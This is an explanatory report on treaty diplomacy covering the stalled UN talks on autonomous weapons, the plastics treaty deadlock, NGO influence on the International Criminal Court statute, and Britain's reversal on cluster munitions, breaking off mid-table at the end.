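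On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted again. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, gives the result as 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Only three states had voted no in 2024, so at least two governments had become more openly hostile, although the two resolutions asked for different things. The new resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Its supporters could easily outvote the objectors in New York, but not in Geneva, where the CCW would hold the negotiations.

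The count of governments that want a treaty shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. The 163 votes are the weakest evidence, because an "instrument" need not be binding and a resolution commits nobody to sign anything. The campaign's monitors list 130 countries as having signalled support for a treaty. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, the campaign counted 98 in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that some of those 98 were only open to negotiating a treaty. Even so, 98 is a clear majority of the CCW's members.

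### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol, an additional treaty attached to the convention. Four of the seven had belonged to the core group on landmines. The seven wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

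Russia first contested who could speak at the CCW. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that two smaller CCW meetings in the week before the review conference ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had insisted that observer organisations speak only in a single slot at the end of the day. Its target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine, but the restriction would also have applied to NGOs. The United States objected to Russia's conditions too. Many UN bodies could have settled the matter by majority vote, but the CCW does not have that option. When the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda as well.

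Most of the bargaining over the mandate then took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last three days:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
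| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first presumed to be a protocol, then not |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. The majority kept making concessions in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States, and had already given up the treaty mandate when Russia raised its last objections. The experts now have until 2028 to draft an instrument. Governments will decide only after that, again by consensus, whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so an opponent can let the drafting go ahead and still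 block a treaty at the end.

The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which had promoted the landmine ban, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

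The mandates give some support to both sides. The experts were to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021, "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and an instrument in 2026. That is some progress, but in none of the three mandates did governments agree that the result would be binding, the issue that had divided them from the start.

### The choices open to a core group

A core group that has majority support but not consensus can stay in the current forum, ask the General Assembly to convene negotiations, or start a stand-alone process, in which willing states negotiate outside any existing forum under rules they choose.

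| Forum | Who sets the rules | Who pays | What it takes to defeat a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | All members, by consensus | The participating states, through shared contributions | One objection |
| General Assembly | A majority of UN members, and then the conference they convene | Usually the UN budget, to which all members contribute | More than a third of those voting, under a two-thirds rule |
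| Stand-alone process | The core group, with the states that accept its aim | Host governments and donors | The same, though most objectors stay away |

A core group needs the least money and diplomatic effort if it stays in the existing forum. No state has to host new talks, and the states that build the weapons already take part. But those states decide how far the talks can go.

The General Assembly can open negotiations over the objections of even the largest powers, as it did for the nuclear ban with 123 votes in favour. The 163 votes of October 2026 would be more than enough, but not all 163 governments would necessarily vote to bypass Geneva. Some may have supported the resolution because it left the talks there. NGOs also tend to have less access to Assembly negotiations. In the nuclear talks, delegates finished the text in meetings closed to both campaigners and the Red Cross.

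A stand-alone process gives the core group the most control. It can set a deadline, draft the text itself and include campaigners in the talks. But someone has to organise and fund the process. For the cluster munition talks, Norway ran a sponsorship programme that helped poorer countries attend, and the UN Development Programme helped administer it. Human Rights Watch calculates that the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear negotiations took between seven and fifteen months from launch to adoption. This makes the method look somewhat faster than it is, since each negotiation followed years of argument elsewhere.

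### What supporters would lose by leaving

The most obvious loss is the participation of the states that matter most to the treaty's aim. The United States, Russia and Israel all develop advanced weapons and oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. A treaty written without them could prevent Austria or Panama from fielding such weapons, but few people are worried that those countries will.

Human Rights Watch replies that producers do sometimes join such talks, and it expects a strong treaty to stigmatise the weapons and so influence states that never sign. Two thirds of the states that had produced or used cluster munitions took part in the talks on those weapons, along with more than half of the states with stockpiles. But China, Russia and the United States were among the third that did not take part. With a similar turnout, talks on autonomous weapons could include most of the countries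 that make them and still leave out most of the weapons.

The talks would lose expertise too. A drone that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that a pilot controls, since the difference may lie entirely in the software. The governments that build such systems know best what an inspector could check and what military secrets a check would expose. Negotiators without that knowledge could still write a clear prohibition but would find it harder to design a way to detect violations. Human Rights Watch accepts that developers' participation "can be valuable" because the technology is so advanced.

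Universal membership is a weaker reason to keep talks in the CCW, which has never had it. By late 2022 the CCW had 126 members and the landmine ban had 164. UN officials also administer the landmine and cluster munition treaties much as they would treaties negotiated inside the UN, which partly answers the worry that a stand-alone treaty would lack legitimacy. A core group that leaves Geneva may well get more states to join its treaty, though not the states it most wants.

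Keeping the talks in a forum where Russia and the United States can block a treaty does not ensure that either will join one. Both have taken part in twelve years of talks without accepting a binding rule, and those talks have so far produced no treaty.

### Why they have not left, and who wants to

Some governments privately told Human Rights Watch that they feared appearing to act in bad faith. They had spent years demanding progress in the CCW, and starting rival talks just as new proposals arrived would appear to undermine those negotiations. Other governments wanted the major military powers involved, considered a UN treaty more legitimate, or expected a humanitarian process to neglect security.

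The talks have also produced useful work. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) credits the expert group with building common ground among states and says its work could provide a basis for a treaty. In 2022, Human Rights Watch told governments to leave the talks, but in September 2026 it urged them to adopt the group's draft text, saying that the further changes it wanted could wait for negotiations (Human Rights Watch 2026). This is reasonable if the draft can later move to another forum. It also means that even the strongest advocates of leaving have kept putting effort into the Geneva talks.

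There has also nearly always been another decision ahead. The experts were to finish their elements preferably by the end of 2025, the review conference followed in 2026, and the new instrument is due in 2028. A government inclined to leave can always find a reason to wait for the next meeting. An opponent that wants to keep the talks in Geneva may therefore do better to concede a slightly stronger mandate every few years than to refuse everything. The sequence of mandates has helped keep the talks in Geneva, though nobody has shown that Russia or the United States planned it that way.

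The calls to leave grew louder around the November conference. Two days before it opened, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the current framework. Løvold concluded after the final night that states serious about the problem would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Belgium, one of the seven sponsors, had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.

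But NGOs, Red Cross officials and retired officers cannot convene a diplomatic conference. Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 each announced its own initiative on the last day of a failed review conference. Neither Farge nor Løvold reports a similar offer from any government in November 2026. The campaign already has a draft text and around 100 sympathetic governments. It seems to lack only a foreign minister willing to host the talks and to annoy Washington and Moscow by doing so.

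### The plastics treaty and the right to vote

The plastics talks show that a majority can be blocked even in a forum where voting is supposed to be possible. Governments began negotiating in 2022 under a UN mandate. Most want a treaty that covers the full life cycle of plastics, including how much the world produces. A bloc of oil producers, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Kuwait, opposes any controls on new plastic, almost all of which comes from petrochemicals. In a *Science* editorial, *UN politics won't deliver an ambitious plastics treaty*, Dauvergne and Allan (2025) add that the United States under President Trump has aligned itself with the bloc.

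In August 2025 negotiators in Geneva again failed to finalise a plastics treaty. The ambitious majority refused to accept a treaty without strong measures and left without an agreement. Its counterpart in the autonomous weapons talks, by contrast, traded away one phrase after another in the same city the following year. Dauvergne and Allan consider the plastics outcome a victory because it prevented a weak treaty. Consensus also gives ambitious states a veto, which they can use if they prefer no agreement to a poor one.

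Some governments and campaigners want to finish the treaty by a two-thirds vote. The draft rules of procedure would allow one as a last resort, but the negotiators have only applied those rules provisionally. The producers argue that nobody can call a vote under rules the meeting never formally adopted. To adopt them, the majority would need the agreement of the same states it hopes to outvote. A stand-alone process avoids this problem because its organisers can settle the voting rule before the objectors arrive, or make acceptance of the rule a condition of attending.

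Dauvergne and Allan propose such a process for plastics. They suggested it could start with a small, invitation-only meeting during the November 2025 climate summit in Brazil, with environment ministers and negotiators taking over afterwards. Without the UN, someone else would have to convene the talks. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include both states and NGOs, did this for the convention on trade in endangered species, which 80 countries negotiated. Dauvergne and Allan also argue that small treaties can grow, citing the Antarctic Treaty, which began with 12 signatories and now has 58 members.

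The Antarctic example is weaker than it looks, because the original 12 signatories included both the United States and the Soviet Union. A plastics treaty among the willing would have to start without the most important powers and add them later. Factories outside the treaty could also expand to supply whatever its members stopped making, unless the members restricted imports as well. Dauvergne and Allan expect some companies to raise their standards anyway to keep access to those markets. How well this works would depend on the size of the markets, and they concede that the coalition would have to avoid alienating China, the world's largest producer of plastics. When they wrote, in October 2025, governments had not agreed on a text or on how to vote on one.

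## How NGOs influenced the negotiation of the International Criminal Court

On 17 July 1998 in Rome, governments voted 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions, to adopt the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. They outvoted the powerful states that objected, which the plastics negotiators have been unable to do. The court tries individuals, from ordinary soldiers to heads of state, for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

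The court is a good case for studying NGO influence because a full draft of its statute existed before the NGO campaign did. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished that draft in 1994, and it can be compared with the 1998 statute. *The International Criminal Court: A global civil society achievement* (Glasius 2006) gives a detailed account of what NGOs did in between. PRIO's *Civil Society Participation in International Criminal Justice* observes that much of the early scholarship praised the NGOs in terms similar to that subtitle, but Glasius also reports their defeats, with dates and counts of who supported what.

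### Two coalitions

The International Law Commission had recommended a conference to turn its draft into a treaty. China, India, Pakistan, the United States and other countries resisted, and in December 1994 the UN General Assembly instead set up a committee to study the text. The five or six NGOs observing were shocked by how ready friendly governments were to compromise. William Pace of the World Federalist Movement, a small New York group that wants a stronger UN, discussed this with a fellow observer, Amnesty International's legal adviser Christopher Hall. On 10 February 1995 their organizations and several others founded the Coalition for an International Criminal Court.

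Pace became the coalition's coordinator and the World Federalists became its secretariat. The large human rights organisations already had strong opinions on the details of the court, while the World Federalists only wanted a court to exist, so the others could trust them to be neutral. Pearson (2006), in *Non-Governmental Organizations and the International Criminal Court*, reports that at least 90 per cent of the secretariat's work was organising and providing services. For three years the coalition's only common position was that the court should be "effective, just and independent", and members lobbied for whatever they liked within those terms.

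The like-minded group, a set of states that coordinated their positions, grew out of the same disappointment. It began in 1995 with ten or fifteen friends who were diplomats on the Assembly's legal committee, from countries including Argentina, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway. By the time of the Rome conference it had 62 members. The NGO coalition spent much of 1997 pressing the group to say what it stood for, and that December the group settled on four positions, including a prosecutor who could open cases independently and a court independent of the Security Council. Because the list was short, governments could join while disagreeing about almost everything else.

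The group's members also ran much of the negotiation. Adriaan Bos of the Netherlands chaired the preparatory talks until he fell ill and Philippe Kirsch of Canada replaced him. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, saw the court and the landmine ban as parts of the same human security policy. Eleven of the fifteen topic coordinators came from the group. The court's opponents had no comparable group. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and most Arab states disliked the plan, but old enmities among them made a joint campaign unlikely.

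### What the NGOs did in Rome

Pearson, citing Pace, says the UN accredited 236 NGOs to the conference, all but a few of which belonged to the coalition. Glasius writes that each sent at least one representative, and that together these representatives far outnumbered any government's delegation. The European Law Students' Association alone brought about forty students. However, 236 was a modest number for a UN conference, since about 3,000 NGOs were accredited to the 1995 women's conference in Beijing.

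Governments arrived on 15 June with a draft containing more than 1,700 sets of brackets, each marking disputed wording. About fifty delegations, mainly from developing countries, had missed the preparatory committee altogether. Several working groups met at once, so a delegation of two or three people could not follow them all.

The NGO coalition formed twelve teams, each assigned to a set of articles, which produced daily reports for NGOs and delegates. The rules let NGOs attend formal sessions but not the informal ones, where much of the bargaining took place. Friendly delegates often told them afterwards what had happened. Several people Pearson interviewed thought it helped that NGOs did not demand to speak or to attend the informal meetings, because this kept governments comfortable with their presence.

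Delegates also read three news services aimed at the conference, one of them published by the coalition. Kirsch and his Canadian colleague John Holmes later wrote that delegates used one of the others, *Terra Viva*, to find out about events they had missed, though it contained some inaccuracies. They also wrote that NGO advice helped governments, especially those with small delegations, understand the statute and therefore accept it. The NGOs influenced these delegations by supplying information and advice they needed and could not easily produce themselves. The NGOs would have had much less influence on the United States, which had one of the largest delegations in Rome.

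Some NGO experts joined government delegations. Canada and Costa Rica included NGO representatives in theirs, and the Italian organisation No Peace Without Justice provided legal help to Bosnia, Burundi, Congo, Senegal, Sierra Leone, and Trinidad and Tobago. These experts brought their own opinions. Andrew Clapham, a lawyer engaged by the Solomon Islands, pushed for the court to have the power to try companies as well as individuals. France wanted something similar, but few other governments did, and the idea failed.

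When a delegation seemed about to give way, the coalition contacted ministers, members of parliament and journalists in its capital. A caucus of sixteen Latin American NGOs lobbied their governments in Rome and at home. According to Glasius, their lobbying appears to have shifted Mexico's position on war crimes and Colombia's on whether the court should cover civil wars. Peru became a much more active supporter after its foreign ministry reached an agreement with NGOs on several issues.

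The coalition also published tallies of which governments supported each option. On 22 June, 15 of the 28 states that spoke about an independent prosecutor were in favour. In July, 61 of 80 were in favour, and a few days later 63 were in favour and 13 against. Few governments had the staff to keep such a count themselves. Delegates faxed the results home, where officials could see that their country would not be alone.

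Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch called the tallies the "single greatest contribution" the NGOs made, but he was describing his own side's work. The coalition that compiled them was not neutral, since it strongly wanted an independent prosecutor, and it counted only the states that spoke. Still, each delegation could check its own entry, so a serious distortion would probably have been exposed quickly.

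### How the statute changed

The main differences between the two texts are these:

| Question | 1994 draft | 1998 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case? | A member state or the Security Council | Also the prosecutor, if a panel of judges agrees |
| Can the Security Council stop a case? | Yes, by withholding permission when it is already dealing with the situation | Only by adopting a decision to pause the case for 12 months, which it can renew |
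| What does a state accept when it joins? | The court's power over genocide; it chooses whether to accept the rest | The court's power over genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, with an optional seven-year exemption for war crimes |
| Which states must consent, apart from cases the Council refers? | For crimes other than genocide, both the state where the crime took place and the state holding the suspect | Either the state where the crime took place or the suspect's own state |
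| Which sexual crimes does it list? | None | Rape, sexual slavery, enforced prostitution, forced pregnancy, enforced sterilisation and other grave sexual violence |

The evidence of NGO influence is strongest for the independent prosecutor. Amnesty International had proposed one in a 1994 report, but not among its main recommendations. In April 1996 a UN press release described speakers as "almost unanimous" in opposing a prosecutor who could open an investigation without the consent of the states concerned. NGOs then made the issue their priority, arguing that states almost never use the complaint procedures in human rights treaties, so a court that waited for states to complain would have little to do. Some also proposed that victims should be able to start cases. According to one coalition member, most of these NGOs did not expect to win that power for victims, but the proposal made an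 independent prosecutor look moderate.

In Rome the United States published a paper arguing that an independent prosecutor would be swamped with complaints. Within two days the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights, an American NGO, published a 28-page rebuttal. Louise Arbour and Richard Goldstone, who had both been prosecutors at the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, argued during the negotiations that the new prosecutor was more likely to have too little power than too much. Kirsch and Holmes later listed the prosecutor's power among the features that might not have appeared "without concerted NGO insistence". Kirsch was in a good position to judge because he put together the final package.

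Governments also made important contributions. In August 1997 Argentina suggested that a panel of judges should approve the prosecutor's investigations, which addressed the fear of a reckless prosecutor. Britain began to soften its opposition only after Labour won the May 1997 election, so the change of government may explain its new position better than the lobbying.

The NGOs' prediction was only partly right. The court's first two investigations, in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, followed requests from their governments. But NGOs had already sent the prosecutor information about Congo, and he had said publicly that he was prepared to seek the judges' permission to investigate if the government did not ask him to. His power to seek an investigation without a government's request may therefore have been useful before he exercised it.

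NGOs had much less influence on the change to the Security Council's role. Under the 1994 draft, a prosecution related to any situation the Council was handling as a threat to peace needed the Council's approval, so any of its five permanent members could stop the case with a veto. Lionel Yee, who led Singapore's delegation, proposed letting cases go ahead unless the Council passed a resolution to pause them, which any permanent member could veto. NGOs had wanted the Council to have no power even to pause cases, but they quietly dropped this demand before the conference ended. Glasius considers their contribution minor. At most, their demand made Yee's proposal look like the middle option.

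NGOs partly succeeded on jurisdiction, a court's legal power to hear a case. They wanted every state that joined to accept the court's power over all three core crimes automatically. The final text requires this, but lets a new member exempt itself from the war crimes provisions for seven years. Kirsch included the exemption to secure France's support. Amnesty International called it a "license to kill". When Glasius wrote, after 97 ratifications, only France and Colombia had used it.

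The NGOs lost the argument over whether the court would need states' consent. Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and the German government all favoured universal jurisdiction, the principle that some crimes are so grave that any court may try them, wherever they happened. Under that principle, the court would not have needed any state's consent. Under the final text, a government that stays outside the treaty and commits atrocities against its own people at home is out of the court's reach unless the Security Council refers the case. Governments settled this in secret talks during the last days of the negotiations.

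Confused terminology had not helped the NGOs' case. Many of them asked for "inherent" jurisdiction, which could mean either that states automatically accepted the court's jurisdiction when they joined or that the court had jurisdiction over everyone. The coalition and the like-minded group both adopted the word. The final rule was still broader than the 1994 draft, since it required consent from one state instead of two. That was enough to alienate the United States, because the court could try American soldiers for crimes committed on a member's territory.

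The provisions on sexual violence also owed a lot to NGOs, though other NGOs opposed them. In February 1997 a few activists at a preparatory session realised that hardly anyone was raising the subject and formed the Women's Caucus for Gender Justice, which had more than 300 member organisations by the time of the Rome conference. Its members could point to the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had appointed an officer for gender issues and was prosecuting rape as a war crime. Anti-abortion groups, backed by the Vatican and Arab states, objected to the word "gender" and to listing forced pregnancy as a crime. The statute includes both, but it defines gender as the two sexes "within the context of society" and says the crime of forced pregnancy does not affect national laws on pregnancy. Glasius concludes that women's groups got many of the clauses they wanted. The wording of these two suggests that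 their opponents also had some effect.

### The last days

After three weeks the delegates had settled many minor points but few major ones. Kirsch invited about thirty governments to a closed meeting at the Canadian embassy one Sunday to discuss a confidential text, and that evening he changed it to reflect some American positions. Two more papers followed, each with fewer options. Meanwhile France secretly sought a renewable ten-year exemption from the rules on both war crimes and crimes against humanity. Germany and others offered a single three-year exemption for war crimes only.

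NGOs could no longer follow the negotiations. Pace later said that until late on Thursday 16 July, he thought only Kirsch, Holmes and a few leaders of the like-minded group knew what was going on. After hearing rumours that the independent prosecutor might be dropped from the text, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and two other organisations sent joint teams to lobby particular delegations. This lobbying may have been unnecessary. Kirsch and Holmes wrote that opponents of an independent prosecutor had already lost by then, although nobody had told the NGOs.

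That night Kirsch presented a final package and asked governments to accept or reject it as a whole. The head of the American delegation, David Scheffer, had already warned that the United States would actively oppose a treaty it disliked. On Friday the like-minded group lobbied for the package to pass unchanged, while several NGOs, not realising it was final, issued press releases attacking it. That evening India and the United States each proposed amendments. Reopening either issue would have meant missing the deadline, so Norway moved that the conference take no action on them, and large majorities voted in favour both times. After the second vote, delegates clapped in rhythm for ten minutes.

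According to Glasius, the United States asked for the final vote, and states voted in secret. Kirsch had in effect given up on consensus the night before, when he presented a text that the United States had not accepted. Buitelaar and Ponzio tell a simpler story in their paper on smart coalitions, in which Kirsch abandoned consensus and pushed for a vote under pressure from Axworthy. Axworthy may well have influenced the decision to give up on consensus. The NGOs did not take part in that decision, but their tallies had shown for weeks that most governments would support an independent court. Under a consensus rule, any one of the seven states that voted no could have stopped the treaty.

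### Sixty ratifications

The statute needed 60 ratifications to enter into force. According to the law professor William Schabas, who attended the Rome conference, people in 1998 expected this to take about a decade. It took less than four years, and the court came into existence on 1 July 2002.

The NGO coalition campaigned throughout this period, urging governments to ratify and helping them adapt their national laws. It grew from about 800 member organisations when the Rome conference opened to between 1,000 and 2,000 by July 2002. It is hard to tell how much the campaign sped up ratification. The like-minded group already had 62 members in 1998, slightly more than the number of ratifications required, so the campaign could concentrate on governments that had wanted the court from the beginning. It made little progress elsewhere. When Glasius wrote, Jordan was the only country in the Middle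 East and North Africa to have ratified. Some countries have since withdrawn from the court, and the United States has imposed sanctions on it.

The coalition did not always prevail, even when most of the states that spoke shared its position. In June 2000, during talks on the court's detailed rules, the United States proposed a rule that might have helped it shield its soldiers from the court. The coalition calculated that 87 per cent of the states that spoke opposed the proposal, but delegates adopted it to leave room for a compromise with Washington.

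### Persuasion or an existing majority?

Deitelhoff (2009), in *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, argues that arguments persuaded undecided governments to support the court in places where conditions favoured open discussion, which she calls "islands of persuasion". Governments created the court even though the United States and other major powers opposed the plans, and states that joined gave up a good deal of sovereignty for uncertain benefits.

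The law professor Cherif Bassiouni hosted meetings in Siracusa, Sicily, between the official sessions, and these seem to fit that description. Officials and NGO experts discussed the draft there informally and as equals. A Dutch diplomat told Glasius that the sunshine and good food had also helped. But the guests were mainly officials who already favoured the court, so the meetings may have done more to refine the text than to win new supporters.

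The rival explanation is that most governments already wanted a strong court, and that the NGOs organised them. Pearson gives this view some support, pointing out that many delegates were already committed to the outcomes NGOs wanted, which makes the NGOs' own influence very difficult to isolate. Glasius reports that many delegates considered an independent prosecutor desirable but needed convincing that it was politically possible. Such a government has little reason to anger Washington over a clause it expects to fail, so the tallies could change its behaviour without changing its opinion. Hill similarly argues that NGOs made the coalition of states larger, more diverse and better informed.

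If a majority already existed before NGOs tried to persuade governments, most governments should have supported the disputed provisions early on. Most did support automatic jurisdiction when Germany formally proposed it in April 1996, before many NGOs had said much about it. But almost all governments opposed an independent prosecutor that month, and in July 1998 63 were in favour and 13 against, which looks much more like persuasion.

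The change was probably smaller than those figures suggest. About fifty delegations joined the talks only in Rome, so they had not taken part in the 1996 debate. Adding a panel of judges had also made the proposal milder. Still, some governments seem to have changed their minds, and the NGOs have a stronger claim to have persuaded them on this provision than on any other.

*Politics and Justice at the International Criminal Court* (Steinberg, 2024) puts more weight on European legal norms and the security interests of the states that joined as sources of the statute. This helps explain which governments were easy to persuade or encourage. A country with few soldiers abroad and no war at home gave up little by joining. France, which had more to lose, bargained for an exemption, and the United States stayed out.

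The treatment of nuclear weapons supports his view. A small group of peace organisations wanted the statute to make the use and possession of weapons of mass destruction a crime. They belonged to the same coalition as the other NGOs and had the same access to delegates, and India and other non-aligned states also wanted the statute to list nuclear weapons as prohibited. But support among those states broke down in Rome, and the final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Peace groups made up only 8 per cent of the accredited NGOs, and human rights organisations dominated the coalition's steering committee, so NGOs put less effort into this proposal than into securing an independent prosecutor. The proposal would also have exposed the leaders of the nuclear powers to prosecution over weapons they considered vital to their security.

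## How a reluctant government changes its position

Britain had more to lose from a ban on cluster munitions than most states had from joining the International Criminal Court. It had fired the weapons in Iraq in 2003 and held tens of millions of the small bombs they contain. It argued for more than a year that it should keep its most modern cluster munitions, but agreed to give up all of them in May 2008, during ten days of talks in Dublin.

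A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, across a wide area. Some fail to explode on impact and stay on the ground, where they injure people much as landmines do. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history based on more than 90 interviews, is the most detailed account of the ban. Borrie, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, also attended the talks. Norway, which led the talks, paid for the book, though Borrie reports the campaign's quarrels and defeats at some length.

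### From Lebanon to Dublin

NGOs launched the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague in November 2003. Adachi writes in *Changing Roles of NGOs in the Age of Globalization* that the coalition used the landmine campaign's network to quickly gather 92 organisations from 43 countries. But governments in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were already finishing a protocol on unexploded weapons in general. Adachi thinks they had taken up this broader subject early to regain the initiative from NGOs and avert a ban on cluster munitions.

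Israel's war in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 brought cluster munitions back into the news. The UN estimated that Israel had fired about four million submunitions, of which hundreds of thousands did not explode. Norway's government had already come to power in 2005 with a policy of banning cluster munitions, according to *Banning Evil*, a student journal article, and in June 2006 had declared a moratorium on using them. When the CCW refused that November to negotiate a treaty, Norway announced its own talks, which became known as the Oslo process. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and later the Holy See joined Norway in a core group.

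The attendance figures below come from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, a report by the campaigns' own research project.

| Date | Place | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | Oslo | 49 | 46 agree to conclude a treaty by 2008 |
| May 2007 | Lima | 67 | First draft discussed |
| December 2007 | Vienna | 138 | Disputes emerge over exemptions and joint operations |
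| February 2008 | Wellington | 106 | 82 accept the draft as the basis for negotiation |
| May 2008 | Dublin | 107 participants, 20 observers | Convention adopted |
| December 2008 | Oslo | 94 signatories, 28 observers | Convention signed |

At Vienna, about fifteen governments began to coordinate as a like-minded group. They wanted a weaker treaty than the draft, unlike the like-minded group in the criminal court talks. Members included Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and even Canada, which had led the landmine ban. They sought exemptions for newer weapons, a transition period in which they could keep using banned ones, and legal protection for soldiers serving alongside Americans. Most African and Latin American states opposed all three.

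The campaign and the core group both concluded that if Britain joined, other American allies would find it easier to follow. Progressive Britain, a Labour-leaning publication, described the country as the third-largest user of cluster munitions in the previous decade and the largest stockpiler among the negotiating states.

### Britain's reversal, step by step

Britain's first commitment was vague and undemanding. In February 2007 it endorsed the Oslo Declaration, which called for a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The drafters deliberately left open whether this meant all cluster munitions. The following month the defence secretary, Des Browne, announced that Britain would give up its "dumb" cluster bombs, which had no means of destroying themselves, but keep two other types. The M85 was an artillery submunition with a self-destruct device, which British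 forces had used in Iraq. The M73, fired in rockets from Apache helicopters, had no such device, but Britain had never used it. In November 2007 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, said in a major speech that Britain aimed to ban the types that caused unacceptable harm.

This position depended on the M85 being safe, and its defenders claimed that 99 per cent worked as designed. At the Vienna conference a month after Brown's speech, Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and a consultancy run by Colin King, a former British army explosives expert, published a study of how the weapon performed in tests and in Lebanon. They found that neither the self-destruct device nor the testing had prevented harm to civilians. Britain had promised to judge weapons by the harm they caused, so campaigners could now argue that the M85 failed Britain's own standard.

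The core group had also redrafted the treaty to shift the burden of proof from campaigners to governments like Britain's. The Vienna draft banned cluster munitions as a category and left a blank space where states could argue for exceptions, so Britain had to show that the M85 was acceptable.

Landmine Action, a British NGO, had been cultivating members of both houses of parliament since 2005. Its allies included Labour and Conservative politicians, a former ambassador to the UN and a retired general, Lord Ramsbotham. Some of them travelled to the conferences to hear what the British delegation was saying. Oxfam joined the campaign partly because it was working with the government on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and thought that Britain would lose credibility on that treaty if it resisted the cluster munition ban.

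On 30 January 2008 campaigners and parliamentarians had breakfast with three cabinet ministers in the office of the foreign secretary, David Miliband. The defence secretary, Des Browne, defended the army's need for the M85. The visitors learned that the government wanted to join the eventual treaty, despite its tough line in the negotiations. Borrie says less about what Miliband and the development secretary, Douglas Alexander, thought of the weapon, so the defence ministry's side of the split is clearer than theirs. The Independent's *UK to scrap cluster bombs as call for world ban renewed* reports that defence chiefs wanted to keep the self-destructing weapons for use against massed troops or insurgents.

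The campaign then tried to weaken the defence ministry's claim to speak for soldiers. Simon Conway, the director of Landmine Action and a former soldier, had the idea of a letter from retired commanders, and Ramsbotham helped recruit them. The letter appeared in *The Times* on 19 May, the day the Dublin conference opened, and urged Britain to give up its remaining stocks. The signatories included Sir Michael Rose and Sir Rupert Smith, two of the best-known British generals of the 1990s. NGOs had also commissioned a poll of nearly 2,000 adults, in which almost 80 per cent said Britain should support a treaty. They told their political contacts that walking out of Dublin would be a public relations disaster.

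Brown made his decision public in two stages. On Wednesday 21 May, his spokesperson said the prime minister had told negotiators to "work intensively" for a ban on weapons that caused unacceptable harm, and had asked the Ministry of Defence to make sure the remaining types posed no risk to civilians. After the Vienna study, the M85 was very unlikely to pass that test. The following Tuesday night, *The Guardian* reported that the government was prepared to scrap both types despite military opposition (reposted by Common Dreams as *UK Ready To Scrap Killer Cluster Bombs*, 2008). Brown confirmed this on 28 May.

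Borrie believes the government had already decided by the middle of the first week. The British delegation had been holding out on several points, but on the second Tuesday evening it dropped most of them almost at once. He takes this as a sign that it had been bargaining for better terms. On 22 May, a day after the first statement, Labour lost a by-election in a seat it had held by 7,000 votes. If Borrie's dating is right, the defeat came too late to cause the decision, though Downing Street had been expecting to lose and badly wanted good news.

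Britain followed through on its change of position. It ratified the convention on 4 May 2010. By December 2013 it had destroyed its stockpile of 190,828 cluster munitions, which contained 38.7 million submunitions, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*.

### Why did Britain move?

Political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that Britain reversed its position because its public commitments and the appeal of leadership narrowed its options. Ministers had promised to ban weapons that caused unacceptable harm, so they could not easily defend one that had evidently done so. They had also told the public that Britain was playing "a leading role", so leaving Dublin without signing up would have been embarrassing. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) compares the landmine and cluster munition treaties and stresses the role of praise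 as well as shame.

Campaigners used both methods on Brown, sometimes in the same sentence. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2008), Conway said after the first Downing Street statement that he was glad Brown was "making good on his previous public commitment" and that he now expected Britain to give up the M85 and M73. Brown had not promised to give up either weapon, but Conway praised him as if his vague promise had been a specific one. Canadian campaigners had used the same tactic on landmines.

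Positions can also move by other routes, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Route | Evidence that would point to it | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|---|
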